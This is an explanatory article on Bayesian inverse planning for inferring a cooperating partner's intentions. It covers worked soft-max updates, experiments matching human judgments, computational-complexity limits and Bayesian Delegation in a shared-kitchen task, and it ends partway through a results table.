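# Inferring a partner's intentions in real time: full inverse planning and satisficing approximations to Bayesian theory of mind

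## How a partner's intention is inferred from its actions

Agents that share a task but have no prior agreement and cannot talk have to infer each other's intentions from their movements. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with two cooks making a salad, who have to chop a tomato and a lettuce and put both on one plate. If each takes a different vegetable, they finish the chopping twice as fast, but if both set off for the tomato, one of them makes the trip for nothing. They can't always split the work, though. When only one cook can use the knife and only the other can reach the tomatoes, they have to work on the same step together. In a narrow kitchen, they can also block each other's way whatever they are doing. In each case, a cook's best move depends on what the other is about to do, but the other's plan is hidden, and a single step across the kitchen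 may fit several plans.

The observer is the agent that makes the inference, and its partner is the other agent, human or artificial. The partner's goal is the end state it is trying to reach, such as a delivered salad. Its intention is the step it is currently committed to along the way, such as fetching a tomato. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to infer such hidden states from behaviour. Bayesian theory of mind is a mathematical version of this ability that starts with a model of how mental states cause actions and uses Bayes' rule to infer the mental states from the actions. It is called inverse planning when the model of the partner is a planner, so that the observer works out how the partner would pursue each possible goal and compares those plans with the actions it saw.

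Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, still call inverse planning a standard cognitive model of theory of mind. The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses the same method in a building task, where a language model predicts what the human would do under each candidate goal.

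### Planning in the forward direction

Inverting a plan requires a model of planning. The usual choice is the Markov decision process, which describes a decision problem by its states, its actions, the effect of each action on the state, and the resulting costs or rewards. In the kitchen, a state records where both cooks are, where the food is and whether it has been chopped. The actions are stepping in some direction and staying put. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Markov decision processes can describe golf, among many other problems. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives this example, in which the state includes the ball's position, an action is a choice of club and shot, difficult shots have uncertain results, and every shot costs one.

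A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and planning is the computation that finds a good policy. Planning also produces Q(s, a, g), the value of taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal g as well as possible. Inverse planning relies on this value throughout. If each step has a reward of −1 and there are no other rewards, Q is minus the smallest number of steps needed to reach g when the first step is a.

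An agent plans based on what it believes about the world. A cook who thinks the tomatoes are in the fridge will walk there even if they are on the counter behind her. The simplest inverse-planning models assume that the partner sees everything, so its beliefs match the actual state.

### From an action back to an intention

Bayes' rule combines what the observer thought before the action with how well each candidate explains the action:

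P(g | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, g) × P(g | s)

The term on the left is the probability that the partner is pursuing g, given that it took action a in state s. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of the action if the partner were pursuing g. The last term is the prior, the probability of g before the observer saw the action. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every candidate g, then divides each product by the total so that the results add up to one. Here g can stand for a whole goal or for an intention. In the salad example, both cooks already know the goal, and the observer is uncertain only about which step its partner has picked.

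The planner enters through the likelihood:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a, g))

This is the soft-max rule, in which exp is the exponential function and the probabilities of all the actions open to the partner add up to one. The best action gets the highest probability, and worse actions get lower ones. If the observer assumed instead that the partner always takes the best action, a single wrong step would have probability zero under the true goal, and the observer would rule that goal out for good.

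The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the observer assumes the partner will choose its best action. As Wang and colleagues explain, the observer treats the partner's actions as random when β approaches zero and as always optimal when β grows without limit. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the costs, because doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β.

### One update by hand

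Suppose the partner stands in a corridor with the tomato four steps to its left and the lettuce four steps to its right. It can step left or right, each step carries a penalty of 1, and β is 1.

If the partner wants the tomato, a left step makes its total path four steps long, so Q is −4. A right step, away from the tomato, makes the total six, so Q is −6. The soft-max rule exponentiates these values, giving exp(−4) = 0.0183 and exp(−6) = 0.0025, then divides each by their sum. The resulting probabilities are 0.88 for the left step and 0.12 for the right. If the partner wants the lettuce, the probabilities are swapped, so a left step has a probability of 0.12.

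The partner steps left. The observer started with even odds, so the two products are 0.88 × 0.5 and 0.12 × 0.5, and the probability of the tomato becomes 0.88. The partner steps left again. The tomato is now nearer and the lettuce further away, but the difference between a good step and a bad one is still two, so the likelihoods are unchanged. The observer now starts from 0.88 and 0.12, and the products are 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.774 and 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014. The probability of the tomato rises to 0.98, and the observer can fetch the lettuce.

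Small changes to the example show how each part of the calculation affects the result. With β at 0.5, the same two steps raise the probability of the tomato only to 0.73 and then to 0.88, because the observer allows for a more erratic partner. A left step followed by a right step returns it to even odds. If the observer knew from experience that this partner takes the lettuce nine times out of ten, then at the original β the first left step would raise the tomato from 0.10 to only 0.45, and the second to 0.86. If both vegetables lay to the left, a left step would be equally likely under each intention and the observer would learn nothing from it. Realistic tasks include many such steps. In a restaurant kitchen, as Baker and colleagues point out, sending a cook for two eggs is equally useful for the frittata and the soufflé.

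### How closely the method matches human judgment

People make inferences of this kind constantly, and in 2009 Baker and colleagues tested whether Bayes' rule combined with a planner describes how they do it. They showed volunteers short animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze with up to three marked goals. In one experiment, the animation paused partway and people rated how likely each goal was. In another, they saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the last, they watched one or more complete journeys and predicted which route the same alien would take from a new starting place.

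The researchers compared the ratings with several versions of inverse planning, which differed in the kinds of goals they allowed, and with a simple heuristic that uses only the most recent move. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Assumption about the goal | Judged during the movement (16 people) | Judged in hindsight (16 people) | New route predicted (23 people) |
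|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal may include a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most recent move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Inverse planning fits people's judgments very well in every column if it has the right set of goals to choose from, but no single set was right for every task. People seem to have considered that an agent might change its mind in the first two tasks and take a deliberate detour in the last. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with β at 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the changing-goal model, because it could explain detours only as noise. An observer who considers too few possibilities may likewise mistake a partner's purposeful actions for erratic ones.

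The heuristic scored 0.96 in the first experiment, and on most trials the full calculation was unnecessary because all the models gave similar answers. The exceptions involved a wall with a gap in it. When the alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, since an alien bound for B would have taken the shortcut. The next few steps fitted both goals equally well, but people remembered the ignored shortcut, which the heuristic discards by design. The heuristic is a limiting case of inverse planning in which the goal may change after every move. It saves the observer from keeping track of the past, but because it is still a form of inverse planning, its success is not evidence that an observer can do without a planner.

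The participants were small groups from one university's subject pool, and they judged dots moving through mazes along paths the experimenters had drawn. A high correlation also shows that a model agrees with people, which does not necessarily mean it is right about the partner.

### Adding beliefs and percepts

The alien in the mazes could see everything, so it could not have mistaken beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, removed that restriction. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building. A model that only matches paths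 to visible goals could not reach this conclusion, because there is no Mexican truck in the scene.

To reach it, the 2017 model replaces the Markov decision process with a partially observable one, in which the agent sees only what is in its line of sight and plans on the basis of what it believes about the rest. The likelihood then becomes a chain:

P(action | belief, desires) × P(belief | percept, earlier belief) × P(percept | situation)

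From right to left, the factors describe how the situation determines what the student can see, how what he sees changes his beliefs, and how his beliefs and desires together determine where he walks. The first factor is the soft-max rule again. The prior now covers every combination of initial belief, desires and situation, and the observer infers all three jointly.

Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios of this type. The model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were had correlations of 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. That comparison is the main argument for using the richer model. The evidence is not entirely one-sided, however, because a formula based on the direction of motion, with ten weights fitted to the ratings, did about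 as well on beliefs (0.77), though worse on desires (0.62).

The second experiment separates the approaches more clearly. In it, 176 people watched an agent search for its favourite food cart and had to work out where the carts were, which the agent could see but they could not. There were 24 possible worlds. The full model reached 0.91, the version without false beliefs 0.63, and the motion formula 0.61, even with 48 fitted weights. Similarly, in a shared kitchen, if the partner opens the fridge, looks inside and heads for the storeroom, the observer learns something about the partner's intention and also that there is probably no lettuce in the fridge.

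### Why something has to be cut

Each of these results depended on a small world whose possible goals the researchers had listed in advance. Baker and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that inferring mental states from actions is an ill-posed problem, because many mental states can explain the same behaviour. They wrote that solving it takes "strong prior knowledge of the structure and content of agents' mental states" and a search through what may be a very large space of interpretations. The 2017 paper adds that its procedure, which considers every combination of belief and desire at once, could become intractable in more complex settings.

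*Incremental Learning of Mental Models for Behavior Understanding* (Pöppel, 2018) explains why exact inference is a problem for machines that have to interact with people in real time. Exact inference has to sum over all combinations of mental states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially as the designer adds more kinds of mental state. The machine must update its estimate and choose an action before the situation changes, so an exact answer about the tomato is of little use if it arrives after the partner has started chopping it.

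The economist Herbert Simon introduced the notion of satisficing in 1955. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) defines it as searching for an option that meets an aspiration level, a minimum the agent will accept, without trying to find the best. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon described two ways to satisfice. A decision maker can find "optimum solutions for a simplified world" or "satisfactory solutions for a more realistic world", and neither is better in general. His example of simplifying was a factory planning production under uncertain demand. The exact problem was impractical to solve, but assuming quadratic costs reduces the best rule to a simple linear formula. That formula is optimal for the assumed costs and may be satisfactory for the real ones.

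An observer in a kitchen faces the same choice. It can consider only the tomato and the lettuce, ignoring the chance that its partner wants a plate or is mistaken about where things are, and compute exact probabilities for those two options. Or it can keep the longer list of possibilities and accept rougher likelihoods, either by planning only a few steps ahead or by replacing the planner with a method that needs less computation. An intention missing from the list can never gain probability, whatever the partner does, but a rough likelihood misleads the observer mainly where the approximation and the full plan disagree, as they would if the planner didn't look far enough ahead to find the gap in the wall.

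Artinger and colleagues find that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the best option can be calculated and the probabilities are known. It can do better when the problem is intractable or when nobody can list the possibilities beforehand. The exact method clearly suits the corridor with two vegetables, where it needs only a handful of multiplications, but probably doesn't suit a busy kitchen with a stranger in it.

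How accurate the observer's inference must be depends on what it will do with the result. Pöppel proposes that for a cooperating system, "well enough" should be measured by speed and the average benefit to both parties, and accepts wrong inferences about the partner's mind so long as the system still chooses suitable actions. In the worked example, the second step raised the probability of the tomato from 0.88 to 0.98, but the observer would have gone for the lettuce at either figure, and at 0.70 as well. A crude method that returned 0.70 in time would have been enough if a wrong guess meant only a few wasted steps, but if it meant giving up the only knife, the observer might reasonably want the better estimate, and the designer would have to cut something else from the calculation.

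## Estimating what exact inference will cost

In a task larger than the corridor example, the observer has to compute a plan for every hypothesis before it can apply Bayes' rule. A designer can estimate how long that will take before building anything:

time per update ≈ number of hypotheses × time to compute one plan

A hypothesis is one combination of the partner's goal, intention and beliefs, so the number of hypotheses is the product of the number of options for each. The observer has to plan for every hypothesis again whenever a change makes the old plans wrong, such as when the partner moves the only knife or another cook blocks the way to the fridge.

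### Counting the hypotheses

In *Satisficing Mentalizing*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) compared a full model with simpler ones on paths that people had taken through a maze with four coloured exits. The person wants to reach one of the four exits but may be wrong about which colour is where, and the colours can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. The person may also know the whole maze or only the parts already seen. Pöppel and Kopp therefore count 4 × 24 × 2 = 192 hypotheses for the full model.

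The factor of two depends on a large simplification. The maze is a grid of 13 by 20 cells, so a model that allowed for every belief about which of the 260 cells contain walls would have to consider 2^260 layouts, or about 1.85 × 10^78. Pöppel and Kopp point out that keeping only the layouts with reachable exits would still leave far too many. They instead borrow the freespace assumption from robotics, under which a person who doesn't know the maze plans as if every unseen cell were open.

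The table applies these counts to an observer that takes an illustrative 20 milliseconds per plan and has half a second available.

| What the observer is unsure of | Hypotheses | Time at 20 ms a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 4 | 0.08 s |
| Goal and map knowledge | 8 | 0.16 s |
| Goal and exit arrangement | 96 | 1.9 s |
| Goal, exit arrangement and map knowledge | 192 | 3.8 s |
| Goal, exit arrangement and every wall layout | 1.8 × 10^80 | 3.6 × 10^78 s |

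Only the first two rows fit the budget. But the estimate assumes a separate plan for every hypothesis, and in this maze many hypotheses can share one. In Pöppel and Kopp's model, the value of a step depends on the remaining distance to the place where the person believes the desired exit to be. Someone who wants the red exit and believes it is at the top of the maze will walk the same way as someone who wants the blue exit and believes that one is at the top. The 96 combinations of goal and arrangement therefore lead to only four destinations. With two kinds of map knowledge, the observer needs eight plans, which take 0.16 seconds. It still has to keep 192 probabilities up to date, but that is only arithmetic. A better estimate separates the two kinds of work:

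time per update ≈ distinct plans × time per plan + hypotheses × time to update one probability

Uncertainty about the rationality parameter β adds little computation for the same reason. Allowing three values of β would triple the number of hypotheses to 576, but the eight plans would stay the same because β only affects how the soft-max rule turns action values into probabilities. Hypotheses could no longer share plans this way if the observer assumed a more sophisticated partner. A person who is unsure where the red exit is might check the nearest exit first and then decide where to go next, and that plan depends on all of the person's beliefs about the four exits.

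In a shared kitchen, the observer also has to work out who is doing what. If there are m sub-tasks and each of n agents can work on any of them, there are m^n possible allocations, including those in which several agents work on the same sub-task. Six sub-tasks give 36 allocations for two cooks, 216 for three and 1,296 for four. At 20 milliseconds per allocation, planning for all of them would take 0.7, 4.3 and 26 seconds. With two cooks, adding a seventh sub-task would raise the count from 36 to 49, while adding a third cook would raise it to 216. Supporting a longer recipe will therefore usually take less computation than supporting a larger team.

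### What a single plan costs

The time to compute one plan depends mainly on how many states the planner has to consider. Value iteration, a common method for Markov decision processes, recalculates the value of every state from the values of the states that can follow it, and repeats this until the values settle. Each pass takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of actions. One person in a known maze has at most 260 possible positions, and the planner can work faster by searching once outward from an exit, which finds the distance to that exit from every position.

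A kitchen has many more states because each state has to describe everything that can change. Suppose the kitchen has 30 squares of open floor and ten counters. Two cooks can occupy the floor in 30 × 29 = 870 ways. The tomato can be on any counter or in either cook's hands, chopped or unchopped, which makes 24 possibilities. The lettuce also has 24, and the plate has 12. Multiplying these gives about six million states. Some of them are impossible because a cook can't hold everything at once, but adding an onion still multiplies the total by 24, to roughly 144 million. If the cooks can get in each other's way, the planner also has to evaluate their moves jointly. Each cook can step in four directions or stay put, so two cooks have 25 joint moves and four cooks have 625.

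Exact inference takes even more computation when the partner's beliefs may be mistaken or incomplete. A partner that cannot see into the fridge has to choose actions that are good on average over what might be inside, and may need to plan when to look. Its planner has to work with probability distributions over states, and there are infinitely many of these even when there are only a few states. The partially observable models that explained the student's search for a food truck require this extra computation.

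### Inference with the plans already computed

Inference can take a lot of computation even when planning takes little. If a designer computed the probability of every action under every goal beforehand, the observer would still have to find the goals that best explain what it saw. Mark Blokpoel and colleagues studied the difficulty of this remaining step using computational complexity theory, which describes how the time to solve a problem grows with the size of its input.

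Complexity theorists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows as a fixed power of the input size, such as n², and intractable if the time grows exponentially, as 2^n does. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, illustrate the difference with a machine that performs 100,000 operations a second. For an input of size 20, n² operations take 4 milliseconds and 2^n operations take about 10 seconds. At size 50, they take 25 milliseconds and 130,312 days.

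Many problems that seem to require exponential time have solutions that are easy to check. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares them to a jigsaw puzzle with no helpful picture on it. Finding the right arrangement may take a long search, but anyone can see at a glance whether a finished puzzle is correct. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly on every input, although nobody has proved it.

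Inference is tractable when the agent pursues one goal at a time. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010), a master's thesis, proves this for all three versions of inverse planning that Baker and colleagues tested on their mazes, including the ones with changing goals and subgoals. The proof uses treewidth, which is roughly the number of variables an algorithm has to consider together. The treewidth of these models is at most five, however long the observer watches.

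In the changing-goal version, if a partner can switch among four goals at any of 20 steps, there are 4^20, or about a trillion, possible goal sequences. Because each goal depends only on the one before it, the observer can instead carry forward four probabilities, one per goal, and combine each with the four possible next goals. This takes 16 multiplications per step, or about 320 in total.

### Several goals at the same time

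People often pursue more than one goal at once. In Blokpoel's example, a boy's stomach rumbles, and he goes to the kitchen, discards a sour apple, and happily eats a candy bar. His mother concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. With three levels of hunger and a yes-or-no desire for sweets, she has only six combinations to compare. But k goals with g possible values each have g^k combinations, so 20 yes-or-no goals have more than a million. Blokpoel proves that finding the most probable combination is NP-hard.

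The proof translates 3SAT, an NP-hard logic puzzle, into a question about a partner's goals. The task in 3SAT is to decide whether a set of yes-or-no variables can be given values that meet every condition on a list. Each condition names up to three variables and a required value for each, and it holds if at least one of them has its required value.

In the translation, each variable becomes a goal that the partner may or may not have, and each condition becomes an action that occurs exactly when the partner's goals meet the condition. A chain of states records whether every action so far has occurred. The observer sees all the actions happen, so Bayes' rule gives zero probability to any combination of goals that breaks even one condition. A method that could always find the most probable combination quickly would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

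One of Blokpoel's examples has five goals and two conditions. The partner must have goal 1, lack goal 2, or lack goal 3, and must also have goal 3, have goal 4, or lack goal 5. Each condition rules out a different four of the 32 combinations, leaving 24, and a person could work this out on paper. With 50 goals and a few hundred conditions, there are about 10^15 combinations to consider, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every list of conditions.

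Exact inference is difficult because of the number of combinations of goals the observer has to compare, which is the same after one action as after a hundred. Shortening the observation doesn't reduce this difficulty. Blokpoel shows that a single action can encode the whole puzzle if its probability depends on all the goals. A longer observation doesn't necessarily help either, because the extra actions might reveal nothing about the goals.

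### What makes several goals manageable

Published results differ on which restrictions make the problem tractable again. In the thesis, Blokpoel states that inference is tractable if there are few simultaneous goals, however many values each can take, or if one explanation is very probable. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2013) revised both claims. According to Zeppi and Blokpoel's summary of the article, inference is tractable if each goal has few possible values and either there are few simultaneous goals or one explanation is very probable. Limiting the numbers of goals, observed actions and available actions together is not enough if the goals can take many values.

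The later version is the one to rely on. The thesis derives its result about few goals from a theorem on treewidth, but Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that bounding the treewidth makes exact inference tractable only when the number of values per variable is also bounded. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in their proofs for a conference paper with the same title as the thesis. The number of values makes a large practical difference, because three simultaneous goals with three values each have 27 combinations, but with 300 values each they have 27 million.

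Designers have some control over the number of values. A kitchen that serves six dishes limits what its cooks can be making, but a household robot might have no such fixed set of possibilities. Zeppi and Blokpoel looked for a natural equivalent in mindshaping, the idea that people make one another easier to understand through imitation, teaching and shared norms. They found that these processes might reduce the number of goals people pursue at once or make actions less ambiguous, but they found none known to limit how many different goals an observer might attribute to someone. Every known tractability result for this model depends on such a limit.

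It is harder to ensure that one explanation is very probable, because that depends on what the partner does. In one of Blokpoel's examples, the most probable combination of goals has a probability of 0.6, so no rival can have more than 0.4, and an algorithm can use that gap to avoid examining every combination. Early in a movement there may be no such gap. Before the partner in the corridor moves, for example, the two vegetables are equally probable goals. An observer that relies on clear evidence to shorten its calculation may therefore be slowest at the beginning, when a prediction would be most useful.

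Even clear evidence about one goal may not make inference tractable if the partner has other goals. *Intentional communication* (van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2011) analyses a receiver who has to work out what a sender means while the sender is also doing something else, like a driver who signals to another car that its lights are off while trying to stay on the road. The receiver wants to know only the message, but the sender's other goals affect how likely each message is, so the receiver has to add up the probabilities over every combination of those goals. With 20 yes-or-no background goals, that means about a million combinations for each candidate message. The problem is NP-hard even if one message is much more probable than the rest. It becomes tractable if there are few background goals and also either few communicative goals or one very probable interpretation.

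These positive results assume that the receiver sees every relevant action and state and knows which goals are worth considering. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that identifying those goals could itself take a lot of computation. In a kitchen, the results would not cover an observer whose partner disappears behind a shelf for part of the task.

### Why approximation does not remove the hardness

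Approximate methods, such as drawing random samples of the partner's goals and keeping those that fit its actions, often work and can save time. But none can be both fast and reliable on every input, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. In the translation from 3SAT, every combination of goals that breaks a condition has probability zero. Even a method that only guaranteed an explanation one per cent as probable as the best would therefore have to find a combination that meets every condition, which is the original 3SAT problem. Random sampling faces the same difficulty. If exactly one combination of 40 yes-or-no goals fits the observed actions, a random guess has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it.

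In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij direct this argument at cognitive scientists who had defended Bayesian models of the mind by saying that people only approximate them. Some researchers had run simulations in which a few samples gave good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues reply that those results cannot hold for all inputs, so the successful cases must have had some special property that the algorithm could exploit.

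It is less clear which properties these are. Kwisthout (2015) wrote that nobody yet knew whether approximation could be tractable under different conditions from exact inference, and the 2016 paper set out to study the conditions under which sampling is tractable. Good results from a sampler in one set of kitchens are therefore weak evidence about how it will perform in kitchens where the partner's goals interact differently. Blokpoel similarly writes in the thesis that an approximation that is actually run needs its own analysis of how much computation it takes.

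### From worst cases to everyday cases

An NP-hardness proof shows that some inputs are hard, but they may not be the ones an observer meets. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, give the example of a travelling salesperson who must visit a set of cities by a short route. The general problem is NP-hard, but if all the cities lie on a circle, the salesperson can go round it. If a few lie inside the circle, the problem is still fairly easy, and it gets harder as the number of cities inside grows. Anyone estimating how much computation an observer needs should look for a similar measure of how far the observer's task is from an easy one.

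The hard cases in Blokpoel's proof describe unusual behaviour. Each action is either certain or impossible, depending on an arbitrary combination of up to three goals, and the goals are linked across the whole sequence. A cook's goals are probably less linked, since fetching a tomato usually serves one dish. If the goals fall into independent groups that affect different actions, the observer can handle each group separately. Ten yes-or-no goals have 1,024 combinations, but two independent groups of five have only 32 each.

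Hardness results also describe how computation grows with problem size, so they are of little use for predicting how long a problem of fixed size will take. An observer can examine 1,024 combinations very quickly if it already has the action probabilities. A problem that counts as tractable can still be too slow. The maze with 192 hypotheses is tractable because it involves one goal at a time, yet computing a separate plan for each hypothesis would take more than seven times the half-second budget. A designer should use the complexity results to identify which quantities must stay small, and the timing estimate to set limits on them.

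### When the partner models the observer too

So far, the partner has planned as if the observer were a fixed part of the environment. A real partner may also be trying to predict the observer. If the tomato is closer to both cooks than the lettuce is, each would prefer to take the tomato but also to avoid a collision. The partner's choice then depends on what it expects the observer to do.

Level-k models cut off this regress by assigning each agent a depth of reasoning. A level-0 cook ignores its partner and takes the nearest vegetable. A level-1 cook assumes its partner is at level 0, expects it to take the tomato, and fetches the lettuce. A level-2 cook assumes its partner is at level 1 and will fetch the lettuce, so it takes the tomato. Deeper reasoning is only useful if the assumption about the partner is right. For example, two level-1 cooks would both go for the lettuce, because each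 would wrongly expect the other to take the tomato.

Interactive POMDPs (partially observable Markov decision processes) apply the same idea to planning under uncertainty. Their uncertain state includes both the physical world and possible models of the other agent, which describe its beliefs, goals and way of choosing actions. Those beliefs may be about the observer's beliefs, and so on down to a fixed level, where the agents stop modelling each other.

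To predict its partner, the observer has to solve a planning problem for each model of the partner that it considers possible. If the partner is also reasoning about the observer, each of those problems contains further planning problems, one for every model of the observer that the partner considers possible. With ten models at each level and no computation shared between them, one level of nesting requires 10 plans, two levels require 10 + 100 = 110, and three require 1,110. At 20 milliseconds per plan, these take 0.2, 2.2 and 22.2 seconds. The number of plans grows this quickly because there are several models at every level. With only one model at each level, as in the example with the cooks, another level adds just one plan.

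Some designers have limited the depth for this reason. Pöppel and Kopp describe PsychSim, a system that Pynadath and Marsella built to simulate school bullying. Each agent has beliefs about the others' beliefs and preferences, but does not consider what the others believe it knows. This depth may be enough for human partners. Pöppel and Kopp cite research showing that people usually reason only one or two levels deep, even though they can manage six or seven. Van de Pol and colleagues cite several studies in which performance dropped noticeably from the fourth level onward.

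Van de Pol and colleagues tested the common assumption that theory of mind is intractable because of nesting. They used dynamic epistemic logic, which represents a situation as a set of possible worlds and records which of them each agent considers possible. It represents events in the same way, because agents may be unsure what has just happened. In one of their examples, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The problem is to decide whether a statement such as "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket" is true after a given series of events. A statement's order is the depth of its nested beliefs, so "Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket" is second-order.

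Van de Pol and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, so they are at least as hard as any problem in NP and may be harder. Limiting the order of the beliefs does not make the problem tractable. Of the restrictions they examined, the only one that did was keeping both the number of updates and the number of possible events in each update small.

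This is partly because each update pairs every possible world with every event that could have happened in it. If a cook moves the lettuce while the partner may or may not be looking, there are two possible events, and the number of worlds can double. After 20 such moments, a single starting world could become about a million. Once all the worlds are listed, checking a nested belief is comparatively easy, because the observer can work outward from the innermost statement and reuse each answer for the next level.

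Nesting can still add computation in inverse planning. The logic has no probabilities and receives its events as input, so the proof leaves out the planning that an interactive POMDP has to repeat at each level. But the proof does suggest that a low limit on the depth of reasoning is not enough to keep the computation manageable. An observer that reasons only about its partner's own beliefs can still face more computation than it can handle if it tries to remember every occasion on which the partner might have seen something.

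A helpful partner may try to make its actions easy to interpret, but it then takes on part of the work itself. Van Rooij and colleagues also analyse the sender, who has to find actions that achieve its practical goals and lead the receiver to the right interpretation. This problem is NP-hard too, and it remains intractable when the sender has few goals of either kind, a restriction that makes the receiver's task tractable. It becomes tractable if the sequence of actions is also short, because the sender can then run the receiver's inference on every possible sequence and keep one that works. With five actions to choose from at each step, there are 625 sequences of four steps and 390,625 of eight.

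### When exact inference is affordable

Exact inference is most practical when the partner has a few known goals and the world does not change in ways that affect its plans, because a designer can then compute the plans before the task begins. In a maze with four exits and a known layout, four searches give the distance to each exit from every cell. For 260 cells and four directions of movement, the observer has to store at most 4,160 action values. When the partner moves, the observer looks up the relevant values, applies the soft-max rule and multiplies the resulting likelihoods by the prior probabilities of the goals. Only these steps have to fit in the time available during the task.

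Adding beliefs reduces this advantage but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. In Pöppel and Kopp's maze, the four plans for a person who knows the layout can be computed in advance. The other four, for a person who assumes that unseen cells are open, may change whenever a new wall comes into view. Recomputing those four at 20 milliseconds each takes 0.08 seconds, which fits within half a second.

In the kitchen with six million states, storing the values of five actions for each of six goals would take about 180 million numbers. That may be acceptable for a kitchen that an agent will use every day, since the designer only has to compute the values once. A new counter or an extra ingredient would make much of the table useless, and a partner whose route depends on where the observer is going could do the same. The observer would then have to plan again during the task, and a designer would need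 to reduce the number of hypotheses or the computation spent on each one.

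## Choosing which intentions to consider and how probable each is at the start

An observer can save planning time by considering fewer hypotheses. Six sub-tasks give two cooks 36 possible allocations. If the cooks can start only two of those sub-tasks now, four allocations remain, and at 20 milliseconds each the planning takes 0.08 seconds instead of 0.72. A designer rules out the other 32 by giving them a prior probability of zero. The prior can also favour some of the remaining allocations, which gives the observer a good guess before it has seen much but doesn't reduce planning time.

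Wang and colleagues do both in Bayesian Delegation, their algorithm for salad-making cooks. They also tested versions with parts removed, so we can estimate how much of the algorithm's success comes from the prior and how much from watching the partner.

### How Bayesian Delegation works

Each cook runs the algorithm separately and keeps its own probability for every allocation of the cooks, itself included, to sub-tasks. It starts by giving zero probability to any allocation that includes a sub-task whose preconditions don't hold. Nobody can put chopped lettuce on a plate before someone has chopped it, so at the start of the salad only the chopping sub-tasks are possible. The remaining allocations get a prior that favours quick work:

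P(allocation) ∝ sum of 1/V over the sub-tasks in the allocation

Here V is the planner's estimate of roughly how many steps a sub-task will take. Suppose one cook needs four steps to chop the tomato and the other needs five to chop the lettuce, but each would need ten if they swapped. The first allocation has a weight of 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45 and the swapped one 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.20, so the first starts out 2.25 times as probable. The cook has to run the planner to get these estimates, but the same run also produces the action values it needs to update the probabilities.

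After everyone has moved, the cook multiplies the probability of each allocation by the soft-max likelihood of every agent's action, including its own, given that agent's sub-task in the allocation. It uses only what an outsider could see, not what it knows about its own intention, so two cooks with the same history tend to reach similar estimates. These may still differ slightly because the planner's search is partly random.

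The cook then picks the most probable allocation and starts on its own sub-task. It acts the same way whether that allocation has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. If its partner has a different sub-task, the cook predicts the partner's moves with a level-0 model, which treats everyone else as standing still, and plans its best route around those moves. If they share a sub-task, the cook plans as if a single controller moved them both, and carries out its own part. These joint plans let the cooks pass a tomato across a counter, although nobody programmed a handover.

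Each cook discards its probabilities and computes a new prior whenever the cooks finish a sub-task or a new one becomes possible. A sub-task with a prior of zero therefore keeps it only until its preconditions are met, but the cook also loses what it had learned about its partner's habits.

Researchers still use the algorithm as a baseline. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) compares it in simulated cooking with a robot that chooses actions to guide the human towards states where their goal becomes clear.

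### Separating the prior from the inference

The tests covered three recipes in three kitchens, with 20 runs of each combination and a limit of 100 steps per run. The recipes were a plated tomato, a tomato and a lettuce on separate plates, and a salad. One kitchen was open, one had a narrow gap between its two halves, and a counter completely divided the third, so the cooks had to pass things across it.

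Wang and colleagues compared the full method with four reduced versions. The fixed version starts with the same prior as the full method but never updates it. The uniform version updates its probabilities but starts with equal ones for all currently possible allocations. The no-sharing version gives zero probability to any allocation in which two cooks work on the same sub-task. The greedy version ignores its partner and takes whichever sub-task it can finish soonest.

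| Version | Steps, two cooks | Steps, three cooks | Steps, partner of another version | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole method | 35.29 | 34.52 | 48.25 | 0.779 |
| Fixed | 37.58 | 41.34 | 50.00 | 0.686 |
| Uniform | 50.42 | 56.84 | 48.84 | 0.689 |
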